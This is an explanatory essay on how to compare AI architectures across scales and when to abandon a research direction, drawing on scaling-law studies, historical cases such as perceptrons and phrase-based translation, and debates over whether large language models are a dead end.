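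Equal tuning means equal effort to find good settings, which may differ between designs and sizes. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) used a rate 20 times higher for models with 100 million parameters than for models with 3 billion. Rules for adjusting the rate in transformers don't automatically work for *state-space models*, a family of recurrent designs based on linear dynamical systems. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) gives separate rules for them.

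### A design that loses every small test

Suppose the reducible error (the loss above its irreducible part) is $2.0\,C^{-0.05}$ for design A and $3.0\,C^{-0.07}$ for design B, where $C$ is compute in arbitrary units. The curves cross where

$$C^{0.02} = \frac{3.0}{2.0}, \qquad C = 1.5^{50} \approx 6\times10^{8}$$

| Compute | Design A | Design B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 1.42 | 1.85 | 31% worse |
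| $10^6$ | 1.00 | 1.14 | 14% worse |
| $10^8$ | 0.80 | 0.83 | 4% worse |
| $10^9$ | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1% better |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.50 | 0.43 | 14% better |

A team that can only run tests of up to $10^8$ units will see A win every time. B would need 45 times as much compute to match A at $10^3$ units, but at $10^{12}$ units A would need 19 times as much to match B.

Comparing the slopes reveals the problem earlier, because B's disadvantage shrinks with every increase in compute. But predicting the crossing requires precise measurements. If the team has measured the 14% gap at $10^6$ correctly, but the exponents differ by 0.018 or 0.022 instead of 0.020, the crossing moves to about 1.3 billion or 350 million units. A 1% error in the ratio at each end of a range from $10^3$ to $10^6$ is enough to cause a mistake that large.

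### How transformers overtook recurrent networks

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, was the standard recurrent design before transformers. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained both on the same text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. At equal numbers of parameters, LSTMs predicted the early tokens in a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. This result is more informative than an average loss because it suggests that LSTMs did worse by making poorer use of distant text. Because the comparison matched parameters and not compute, it can't show which design needed less compute to train.

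In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared how much compute transformers and LSTMs need, using models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and tuning the learning rate separately for each design. The transformer's reducible error fell with compute $C$ as $C^{-0.093}$ and the LSTM's as $C^{-0.067}$. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The fitted curves cross at roughly $10^{13}$ operations, a thousandth of the smallest budget in the fit, so the transformer was ahead throughout the tested range. They trained the models on passages of only 128 tokens, and longer passages would probably have widened the gap, given what Kaplan and colleagues found about later tokens.

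The switch to transformers was a *scale-dependent* improvement, meaning that its benefit grows with compute. Most other changes don't seem to work this way. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four later improvements from their transformer, its exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. They extrapolated to 2023 training budgets and estimated that better algorithms had cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,360 since the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that reduction came from the switch to transformers and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data, both of which are scale-dependent.

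The total is very uncertain, because the 2023 budgets were far larger than those in the experiments. With the losses at $10^{16}$ operations held fixed, varying the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way gives totals from 485 to about 36,000. The scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every case.

Scale dependence can also hide a plateau in algorithms. A *mixture-of-experts* transformer, which uses only part of its network for each token, needs about half the compute of an ordinary transformer at any size. A series of ever-larger models of this kind appears to gain about 63% in efficiency a year over LSTMs, because LSTMs fall further behind as compute budgets grow. The series gains nothing over ordinary transformers after the first twofold saving. A laboratory that had stopped finding better algorithms could therefore still report exponential progress by choosing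 an old enough baseline.

### Ten designs in 2022

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 models of ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. Four of the designs show how much the ranking can depend on size:

| Design | Loss of smallest model | Loss of largest model | Slope against compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.47 | 1.49 | 0.54 |
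| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 1.55 | 0.44 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 1.75 | 0.32 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.16 | 0.25 |

The Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had designed, was slightly ahead at the smallest size and behind at the largest. Lightweight convolutions, which combine information only from nearby tokens, started almost level with the transformer and ended far behind. The ordinary transformer had the steepest slope of all ten designs, although it wasn't the best at every budget. (The largest Performer in the table has only a quarter as many parameters as the largest transformer, so the slope is the fairer comparison for that row.)

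Tay and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, not with the same compute, so their slopes are rougher than those from a compute-matched study. A slope can also reflect how well researchers scaled up a design. The Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model, had a slope of only 0.23, and its largest version had a higher loss than the next smaller one. Tay and colleagues acknowledge that they scaled up the largest version poorly. Mixture-of-experts models have since become common at the frontier.

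### The return of recurrent layers

Performer was designed to make the computation needed for attention grow only in proportion to the text's length. Its results made that goal look unpromising, but newer designs with the same aim have done much better.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, compared a transformer with a hybrid in which three of every four layers are recurrent and the fourth uses attention. They trained both at seven sizes, from 60 million to about 1 billion parameters, with five amounts of text per size and the same data and optimiser settings. The exponents were statistically indistinguishable. With the exponents fixed at a shared value of 0.22, the coefficient on the data penalty was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% intervals didn't overlap.

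That 12% difference matters more than it seems to. For the same data penalty, the transformer needs

$$\left(\frac{94.9}{83.7}\right)^{1/0.22} \approx 1.8$$

times as much text. But if the exponents really are equal, the saving doesn't grow as the data penalty shrinks. With compute growing fivefold a year, a saving of 1.8 times is worth about four months of growth. On this evidence the hybrid has overtaken the transformer, but the transformer is not a dead end.

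Merrill and colleagues then trained a hybrid with 7 billion parameters on up to 6 trillion tokens. It matched the MMLU score of Olmo 3, a similar transformer, with 49% fewer tokens, and matched its loss on web text with 35% fewer. At the end of pre-training, the hybrid was better at maths and multiple-choice questions but worse at code. After further training on selected data, it led in every main category, although a larger batch size and slightly different data could explain some of that lead.

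One of the hybrid's headline gains over Olmo 3 came partly from the method used to adapt it to long texts, not only from its architecture. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3. When adapted with the same method as Olmo 3, the hybrid scored 76.9, which reduced the gain from 14 points to 6.

The hybrid's advantage in loss at larger compute budgets is also less certain than the final model's results suggest. At $10^{22}$ operations, the hybrid's loss is 0.042 below the transformer's on the fitted curves, but the 95% interval runs from 0.14 below to 0.06 above.

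Merrill and colleagues also tested why a mixture might work. On short programs, transformers were nearly perfect at retrieving a stored value but failed to keep track of a value that changed many times. Recurrent networks had the opposite weakness. The hybrid handled both tasks. It also solved problems that combined the two skills, while both pure designs got worse as those problems became harder.

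A purely recurrent design may be competitive too. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports 672 training runs with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. At equal compute, xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, had a lower loss than a transformer across almost five orders of magnitude. But Beck and colleagues work partly for the company behind xLSTM, and they trained both designs with settings derived from xLSTM's recipe. Their transformer was based on Llama 2, from 2023. An independent comparison with a newer, separately tuned transformer would be stronger evidence.

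Companies have found it harder to replace attention in their products. In October 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax said that its M2 model used full attention because forms of attention that need less computation could not yet definitively beat it in a real product (MiniMax, 2025). According to VentureBeat, the company had found in tests that these forms damaged the model's ability to connect clues from different parts of a long document. MiniMax did not say that efficient attention was finished, as tscholak (2025) pointed out in *Trouble in LA LA Land* after some readers drew that conclusion. By May 2026, the company was preparing a successor, M3, with a new form of *sparse* attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.

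### Diffusion language models

An ordinary language model generates text one token at a time, from left to right. A *diffusion* language model starts with masked tokens and can fill in several at once, which makes it faster. A widely cited study found that diffusion models needed about 16 times as much training compute as ordinary models to reach the same loss.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, tested that figure with about 1,700 models of up to 2.1 billion parameters. They changed the scoring and then the design:

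| Scoring and design | Compute multiple |
|---|---|
| Old scoring, whole text at once | 17.8 |
| Exact scoring of the same models | 12.8 |
| Text divided into blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 |
| Separate parts for reading and generating | 7.8 |
| The same, with blocks of 8 | 4.6 |
| The same, with blocks of 4 | 3.0 |

The first improvement came entirely from a change in measurement. The old method scored models on filling in tokens in random orders that they never use in practice, and it gave only an upper limit on the loss. The last two improvements have drawbacks. Smaller blocks reduce how many tokens a diffusion model can generate at once, and they make it more like its rival, since a block of one token would be ordinary left-to-right prediction.

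The original diffusion design had a slightly steeper slope than the ordinary models, with an exponent of 0.0659 compared with 0.0618. A steeper slope is useful only if the curves cross at a budget someone can afford. Taken literally, these curves cross at about $4\times10^{36}$ operations, some 200 billion times the compute used for GPT-4.

Wang and colleagues also trained a few models with three times the largest budget used in their fit. All the losses were about 1.1% higher than predicted, but the gaps between designs were almost exactly as predicted. Benchmark scores broadly followed the same order as the losses. But they used the same learning rate for every model, which may have suited some designs better than others.

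Diffusion could still be the better choice for a company that generates a lot of text. Suppose a diffusion model with 16-token blocks costs 6.3 times as much to train as an ordinary model, as in this study, but cuts the cost of generating text by a factor of 2.5, in line with the speeds reported for some open-weight models. The diffusion model would be cheaper overall if generating the company's text with the ordinary model cost more than about nine times as much as training that model.

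The result also depends on which input is scarce. Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which diffusion models eventually overtook ordinary ones when both trained repeatedly on the same limited text. If good text runs out before compute does, a design that uses compute less efficiently but learns more from each document could perform better.

The evidence for *uniform* diffusion, which replaces tokens with random ones instead of masks, is less direct. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that it scaled slightly better than masked diffusion in models with 25 million to 570 million parameters. Because earlier work had found that masked diffusion and ordinary models scale at similar rates, the paper suggests that uniform diffusion could outscale both. But a direct comparison cited by Wang and colleagues found that uniform diffusion needed 23 times as much compute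 as an ordinary model. Both results can be true, because a design can improve quickly as compute increases and still start very far behind.

### Ways to misjudge a rival

- *An untuned baseline.* Gundlach and colleagues tried their LSTM with settings recommended in 2017 for *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Its loss was 6.5. Without dropout it was 5.9, so anyone who had copied the old recipe would have exaggerated the transformer's lead.
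- *A single scale.* Merrill and colleagues also tested a purely recurrent network. At 1 billion parameters, it needed more text than the transformer to reach the same loss. Their curves predict that at 70 billion it would need only about 60% as much. That prediction goes far beyond their data, but a test at 1 billion alone would have given no hint of it.
- *Loss without task results.* In the study by Tay and colleagues, the largest Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the network, had the same loss as a smaller ordinary transformer, 1.61. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it scored 68.0 and the ordinary transformer 78.3.
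- *Unequal engineering effort.* Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and a new design rarely gets the same attention. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example from training methods. Researchers long believed that a simple method called SGD was inherently worse for transformers than the more elaborate Adam, but a later study found only a small gap with the right settings.

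### The hardware lottery

Engineering effort also depends on the available chips. Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often succeed because they suit existing hardware and software, even if they aren't better than their rivals. Suitable chips for neural networks, for example, arrived decades after the networks were invented.

One of Hooker's examples is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects and the positions of their parts. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialised chips that researchers use for neural networks. Designing a new chip takes two to three years and typically costs $30 million to $80 million, so manufacturers build chips for network designs that already have customers. This makes popular designs even cheaper to run and gives researchers another reason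 to avoid the alternatives. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

Comparing both the operations and the hours that designs need for training helps to distinguish an inefficient design from one that current chips and software run poorly. Suppose a rival needs as many operations as a transformer to reach the same loss, but runs at 10% of a chip's top speed while the transformer runs at 40%. The rival takes four times as long to train, but better software or a different chip could close the whole gap. If it instead needed ten times as many operations, it would still take ten times as long even when both ran at 40%.

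By this test, a lack of suitable chips doesn't explain why diffusion models take more compute to train. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion might be a better design that researchers neglect because it lacks efficient hardware. But the multiples that Wang and colleagues measured are based on operation counts, which don't depend on how fast a chip runs each design. When generating text, diffusion models suit current chips better. An Nvidia H100 has to do about 300 operations for every byte it reads from memory to stay fully busy. Generating one token at a time for 8 users leaves most of its capacity idle, while generating blocks of 32 tokens for the same users comes close to filling it.

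Classical recurrent networks train slowly on modern chips because each step has to wait for the one before, while a transformer can process all the tokens in a training passage at once. This slowness can't have directly caused the LSTM's shallower slope, which is also measured against the number of operations rather than training time. It could have caused it indirectly, because researchers try fewer versions of a design that takes a long time to train.

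The best evidence that an architecture stalled through bad luck comes from removing the obstacle and repeating the comparison. *ParaRNN* (2025) describes a way to train classical recurrent networks in parallel. Networks trained this way performed competitively with modern architectures, without the old disadvantage in training speed. At least part of their earlier disadvantage therefore came from how they had to be trained. Larger training runs are needed to show whether they also improve with scale as fast as transformers do.

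## Deciding whether to drop a research direction

Classical recurrent networks looked like a dead end for years, until researchers found a way to train them in parallel. Laboratories can't fund every stalled direction in case someone finds a similar fix, but dropping one too early can delay a field by decades. Whether to drop a direction depends on why progress stopped, how much another attempt would cost, and how much a success would be worth.

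### Five questions

1. *Which component does the known limit attach to?* A limit on one part of a method, such as its training rule or its data, is a reason to replace that part. It is a reason to drop the whole direction only if the direction makes no sense without that part.
2. *Is there an untried remedy for the identified cause?* The remedy has to match the cause. More computing power won't fix a checker that rewards wrong answers.
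3. *Does the programme still predict new results, or does it only patch old failures?*
4. *Does a rival win at equal inputs?* Answering this takes a controlled comparison at more than one scale.
5. *Is each gain costing more than the last?* Rising costs aren't fatal by themselves. Companies kept paying them in pre-training because they wanted the resulting models.

The questions about predictions, rivals and costs cover a direction's recent record, which can look just as bad when the direction needs one more idea to work as when it is a dead end. The questions about the limit and its remedy cover the causes of that record.

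### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The question about new predictions comes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who judged whole research programmes instead of single theories (*Imre Lakatos*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016). A programme has a *hard core* of assumptions its supporters refuse to give up, and a *protective belt* of others they adjust when a prediction fails. For example, when a planet strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity and looked for another body pulling on the planet.

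A programme is *progressive* if its successive theories predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to predict when and where a comet would return, and it did. A programme is *degenerating* if it stops making new predictions or the new ones keep failing.

A team makes a new prediction when it forecasts the loss of a training run ten times larger than any so far, then trains the model to check. A team that adds a special rule for each question its system got wrong is only patching. Lakatos's co-author Elie Zahar proposed that a known fact should also count in a theory's favour if nobody had designed the theory to explain it. By that standard, a good score on a ten-year-old benchmark counts in a method's favour if the developers didn't tune the method to that benchmark.

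A programme can also keep publishing while it drifts away from its goal. Lakatos's example was the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set out to show how evidence supports scientific theories and ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. The papers mostly solved problems that earlier papers had created. Counting a field's publications would miss this drift, so it is better to count results on the original problem.

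Lakatos's test can give the wrong answer. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working with Lakatos, judged that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ scores were degenerating compared with hereditary ones. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that scores had risen too much between generations of the same populations for heredity to be the reason, and the environmental programme took the lead.

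The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that cases like this pose a dilemma. If funders cut off degenerating programmes, they will end some that would have recovered. But if judging a programme to be degenerating has no consequences, Lakatos's rules hardly differ from "anything goes". Lakatos answered that the rules were for appraising programmes, not for advising scientists or funders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the problem as still open.

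A funder can avoid part of the dilemma by treating the verdict on a programme as evidence about its chance of success and considering cost separately. A degenerating programme whose next experiment costs $10,000 may be a better bet than a progressive one that needs $100 million.

### What Minsky and Papert proved about perceptrons

The best-known premature verdict in AI concerns the *perceptron*, a neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert called these networks "the simplest learning machines" and proved theorems about what they could and couldn't do.

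The simplest failure is a task called exclusive-or, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and threshold $\theta$, a single unit would need

$$0 \le \theta, \qquad w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$$

The second and third conditions make $w_1 + w_2$ greater than $2\theta$. Since $\theta$ isn't negative, the sum is also greater than $\theta$, which contradicts the last condition. So no training method can find weights that satisfy all the conditions.

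But this limit attaches to having a single layer of adjustable weights. If a unit $h$ between the inputs and the output fires only when both inputs are 1, the output unit can fire when

$$x_1 + x_2 - 2h > 0.5$$

which solves the task. Researchers knew by 1961 that intermediate units removed the restriction. They lacked a dependable rule for training several layers at once. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried for years to find one, then gave up and moved to signal processing, where the learning rule it had invented for neural networks became a standard part of modems and echo cancellers.

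In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert wrote little about networks with more than one layer. Their "intuitive judgement" was that the extension to such networks would be sterile, and they added that someone should investigate it. Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) acknowledged that the book had demonstrated "something much less than this" and had misleadingly suggested that one-layer networks were the heart of the field. He also admitted to some hostility towards neural networks, partly because they were absorbing research money.

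Papert thought it was a mistake to ask whether neural networks were good instead of what they were good *for*. A small one-layer perceptron can easily tell triangles from squares, but only a very large one can tell whether a figure is in one piece. Listing tasks like these helps researchers locate the method's limit, which they can't do with a single verdict on the method.

By the mid-1980s, researchers could train networks with intermediate layers, the ancestors of today's language models. One of these networks learned exclusive-or after 2,232 repetitions. Papert remarked that an observer could be impressed that it had learned at all or dismayed that it had learned so slowly.

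The right decision in 1969 was therefore to keep some people working on a rule for training networks with several layers. This doesn't mean funders should have spent heavily on bigger perceptrons. Several capable groups had already looked for the rule and failed, and Rosenblatt's funding had begun to shrink before the book appeared.

### Expert systems and phrase-based translation

Expert systems, the most successful branch of AI in the years after *Perceptrons*, applied rules that programmers wrote after consulting specialists. One of the best known, XCON, worked out which parts the Digital Equipment Corporation had to include in each computer order. By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and its maintainers were changing roughly half of them every year.

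XCON was useful, so its method was not a dead end for a company that wanted correct orders. As a route to general intelligence, the method was limited by its defining feature, rules written by people. Each new area of knowledge required people to write more rules and keep them consistent with the old ones. A system that learned its rules from data would have avoided this, but it would have been a different research direction.

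Phrase-based machine translation ended differently. These systems cut a sentence into short phrases, looked up translations collected from bilingual text, and assembled the most fluent combination. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues at Google trained a neural network to translate whole sentences. On a standard English–French test, the network scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. A phrase-based baseline scored 33.3, and the best existing system scored 37.0. Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016.

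Which translation method scored higher depended on the amount of training data. In a 2017 comparison on English–Spanish by Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles, neural translation scored 1.6 and phrase-based translation 16.4 when both learned from 0.4 million words. With 386 million words, the neural system scored 31.1 and the phrase-based system 28.4. A team with little text would have had good reason to keep using phrase-based translation, but it would have been wrong to predict that the method would win in general.

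The comparison below shows the decision each question would have led to at the time and whether that decision was right. Expert systems are judged here as a route to general intelligence.

| Question | Neural networks, 1969 | Expert systems, 1987 | Phrase-based translation, 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the limit? | In the single layer: continue (right) | In hand-written rules: drop (right) | In translating phrase by phrase: drop (right) |
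| Is there an untried remedy? | A training rule for more layers: continue (right) | None that kept the rules hand-written: drop (right) | Using a neural network to choose between outputs, which raised BLEU to 36.5: continue (wrong) |
| Are there new results? | Few: drop (wrong) | Mostly repairs: drop (right) | Unclear |
| Does a rival win? | Ordinary programs easily checked whether a figure was in one piece: drop (wrong) | No rival could do most of the same jobs: continue (wrong) | Neural translation, given enough text: drop (right) |
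| Are costs rising? | Bigger machines brought small gains: drop (wrong) | Half the rules changed every year: drop (right) | Unclear |

Only the question about the limit gives the right answer in all three cases. But it is also the easiest to answer with hindsight, and three well-known cases can't establish how reliable it is. Still, the perceptron column shows why a poor recent record isn't enough reason to drop a direction when someone can name the faulty part.

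Sometimes a founder of a research direction later recommends dropping it. In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, which holds that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could learn equally well if trained alone. Finding the small network in advance would save a lot of training. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) reports strong evidence that such networks exist. But the original method finds them by training the large network first, so it saves no training, and years of work on finding them earlier have produced no practical method. Current chips might not run such networks much faster anyway. Frankle has since said that people shouldn't be working on lottery tickets as a research area, though the idea has influenced other ways to shrink networks.

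The hypothesis seems to be true, but there is still a case for stopping, because the known remedies have failed and even a success might be worth little.

### Grokking and the risk of stopping early

A flat result can also come before a sudden improvement. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on datasets generated by simple rules, such as arithmetic tables with some entries missing. In some runs, a network memorised all its training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones. Long afterwards, its accuracy on new examples rose to 100%, which the researchers called *grokking*. Anyone who had stopped the run when the training error reached zero would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

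Researchers disagree about how common this is outside small experiments. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that it rarely matters in practice, because it weakens as datasets grow and attempts to find it in realistic settings had failed. They add that the jump often looks less dramatic when plotted as loss instead of accuracy.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They compared ten copies saved during pre-training and found that performance in each subject began to improve some time after the model had memorised enough related text, and that it improved steadily, not in a single jump. Maths and coding needed much more memorised text than common-sense questions did. Their charts of sudden jumps are weaker evidence, because they grouped test questions by when the model's answers became consistently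 right, so each group's score was bound to rise at about that time.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) divided grammar examples by whether the key phrase had appeared in a given stretch of training text. It too found that the ability to handle unseen phrases developed late, for five grammatical patterns.

A developer who suspects a delay can try to shorten it. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that in ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, the training settings can lengthen the delay or remove it. Its experiments suggest that the same holds for some neural networks. Power and colleagues found that smaller datasets need more training before a network generalises, so adding data should also shorten the delay. If the test score stays flat after the developer changes the settings,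 adds data and tries one much longer run, the case for stopping is a lot stronger.

Grokking doesn't justify waiting indefinitely, because researchers use the word only for runs that eventually improve. They rarely publish runs that never improve, so the published cases can't show how often waiting leads to improvement.

### Calculating whether to try again

The evidence from failed attempts can go into a simple calculation. Suppose a laboratory starts with a 30% chance that a direction is a dead end. Each remedy it tries has a 40% chance of success if the direction is alive and a 5% chance if it isn't. (Success here means a gain worth having, which can happen even in a direction that will never reach its main goal.) After $n$ failures, Bayes' rule gives

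$$P(\text{dead end}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.95^n}{0.3 \times 0.95^n + 0.7 \times 0.6^n}$$

An attempt is worth making if the payoff from success, multiplied by its probability, exceeds the cost:

| Failures so far | Chance of a dead end | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Payoff needed, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 29.5% | 3.4 |
| 1 | 40% | 25.9% | 3.9 |
| 2 | 52% | 21.9% | 4.6 |
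| 3 | 63% | 18.0% | 5.6 |
| 4 | 73% | 14.5% | 6.9 |

After three failures, the direction is probably a dead end, but a fourth attempt still makes sense if success would be worth more than about 5.6 times what the attempt costs. The calculation includes what the failures revealed but not the money already spent.

Each failure multiplies the odds of a dead end by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, while a success divides them by 8, so one success outweighs four failures. This assumes the attempts are independent. Three versions of the same idea can all fail for the same reason, and then they count for little more than one failure.

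The starting estimate matters too. Someone who initially put the chance of a dead end at 60% would put it at 86% after three failures, and would need a payoff of ten times the cost to justify continuing.

A direction that is probably still alive may not justify another attempt. If each remedy had only a 15% chance of working in a live direction, three failures would be weak evidence of a dead end, raising its probability only from 30% to 37%. But the next attempt would have just an 11% chance of success, so its payoff would need to be about nine times its cost.

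The payoff threshold also leaves out what else the laboratory could do with the money. If the laboratory can afford only one project, and a rival direction offers a 30% chance of the same payoff at the same cost, it should choose the rival. But a success may open up further work, which the laboratory should count as part of the payoff.

### Why a field should keep more directions alive

A laboratory usually keeps only part of the benefit of a discovery, because competitors copy it. Suppose a fourth attempt would return ten times its cost to the whole field, but the laboratory that made it would keep only 40% of that. The laboratory would get back four times its cost, less than the 5.6 times it needs, so it would stop even though the field would gain from another attempt.

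Spreading the risk is another reason. Suppose ten laboratories can each make one attempt at the same time, either on a leading direction with no failures so far or on a second one that has failed three times. Given the chances in the table, each laboratory deciding alone would choose the leading direction, which has a 29.5% chance of success, over the second, which has an 18% chance.

If all ten attempts go to the leading direction, the chance of at least one success is 82%. If seven go to the leading direction and three to the other, the chance rises to 86%. At least one of ten attempts on the leading direction would almost certainly succeed if it were not a dead end. The main risk is therefore that it is a dead end, and a few attempts on the other direction guard against that.

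With only two attempts, however, it is better to spend both on the leader. This gives a 48% chance of at least one success, compared with 42% for one attempt at each direction. Splitting begins to help at the fifth attempt, because after three failures the leader would be no more promising than the alternative. A field that can make more attempts should therefore pursue more directions.

### Has attention in AI become too narrow?

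*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI researchers are converging too much on the winning approach and using up the variety of ideas the next breakthrough will need. The study covers 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025, 73,089 peer reviews and the careers of 3.7 million researchers.

The study measured how concentrated the keywords were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every keyword is equally common and close to 1 when a few dominate. It also classified each researcher under AI, systems or theory for each year, based on where they published most of their papers.

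| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Concentration of keywords | Rose from 0.26 to 0.33 after 2017, having stayed flat since 1990 |
| Concentration of citations | Rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69, then eased slightly |
| AI's share of computer science papers | Rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025 |
| Researchers' moves between fields | 54% of 918,862 moves ended in AI |
| Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, out of 5 | Fell from 3.9 in 2017 to 2.9 in 2025 |

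The break in 2017 coincides with the invention of the transformer. The computer science literature had already been growing before then without becoming more concentrated, so growth alone probably isn't the cause. The 54% figure for moves between fields is less dramatic than it sounds, because up to half of all moves could have ended in AI even if as many moves had left AI as entered it. The figure still implies a net gain of at least 70,000 moves.

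In Lu and colleagues' model, researchers are most likely to switch about 32 years after their first paper. Lu and colleagues call this mid-career, though most people would call it late, and they report the peak as "age 31.8" because they count age from a researcher's first paper.

To measure exhaustion, Lu and colleagues treated every noun in the papers' titles and abstracts as an idea. They counted an idea as active once at least ten papers had used it in each of two consecutive years, and as inactive after three years below that standard. The number of new ideas surged after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and again after the transformer, but declined each time. Late in each cycle, the number of active ideas also fell below its fitted ceiling, slightly in the AlexNet cycle and far below it in the transformer cycle. The number of active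 ideas has begun to fall again since 2022, though Lu and colleagues say this period is too short for a definite conclusion.

The evidence for exhaustion is much weaker than the evidence for narrowing. The fitted curve has six parameters, and the cycle from 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly values, so the curve could match almost any pattern. Counting nouns is also a crude way to count ideas. If researchers who used to have five names for similar methods all start calling them "transformers", the count falls without any idea being lost. The drop in reviewers' confidence may partly reflect a changing sample, because ICLR is the only conference listed with reviews from before 2021.

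In structural biology, Lu and colleagues found a similar rise and fall after cryo-electron microscopy, a method for imaging molecules. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, produced a smaller burst of new ideas but a strong rise in active ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold reopened research on proteins whose structures nobody had been able to solve. A breakthrough in one direction can therefore revive others that had stalled.

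Lu and colleagues also simulated a rule, adopted by some conferences, that makes authors review more papers if they submit more. In the simulation, the accepted papers clustered around the tastes of the most prolific authors. This result depends on the settings Lu and colleagues chose, which penalise a mismatch with the reviewer's taste 7.5 times as heavily as a loss of quality, and they present it only as an illustration of what could happen.

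The main counterargument is that concentrating research on one approach can be efficient, because researchers can share software, data and chips and build directly on each other's results. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn regarded such convergence as the normal state of a science between revolutions. Recent AI history gives some support to the case for concentration, since research narrowed sharply after 2017 and large language models followed within a few years.

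Lu and colleagues reply that a field can exploit its leading approach while preserving the variety needed to find a successor. They haven't shown that the loss of variety since 2017 has made another breakthrough less likely, and they accept that nobody can yet predict where one will come from.

The case for concentration is strongest where attempts are very expensive. Few companies can afford a frontier training run, so it makes sense for them to put most of their training budget into the most promising approach. The case is much weaker for small experiments, which thousands of groups can afford. The search for a way to train several layers was this kind of work, and today's AI field could fund many such searches for less than the cost of one large model.

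## Applying the tests to large language models

AI's largest research bet today is on large language models, yet several well-known researchers think they are a dead end. A dead end is a direction whose ceiling lies below its goal, so the claim means little until someone names the goal. People who argue about language models usually have one of these in mind:

- *Useful software*: products that people will pay for.
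- *Automated research*: systems that can do most of the work of improving AI.
- *Human-like general intelligence*: a system that can learn almost anything a person can, from a similar amount of experience.

Many critics accept that language models make useful software. In *A Bear Case*, a pessimistic forecast on the forum LessWrong, Ruthenis (2025) expected them to be very useful tools throughout the economy by the 2030s, but not general intelligence. The critics' arguments are mostly about human-like intelligence, while the best recent evidence is about automated research.

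### What the critics think is missing

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models lack an adequate *world model*, an internal picture of how things work that lets a system predict what its actions will do. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, quotes him: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He argues that human-level planning needs a good world model and that learning to predict the next word can't produce one. His alternative, JEPA, predicts a compressed summary of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. A robot running one version could follow commands to move objects it had never seen before.

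The best reply challenges the premise about prediction. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The model developed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves. But in a later study, transformers that gave nearly flawless driving directions in New York City had an internal map full of impossible routes. So predicting the next word can produce a world model, but good answers don't prove that a model has one. Both studies used models trained on one narrow task, so they are weak evidence about the largest language models.

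LeCun's sentence also includes the words "just by scaling", so a language model that reached human level through RL and new training methods wouldn't contradict it.

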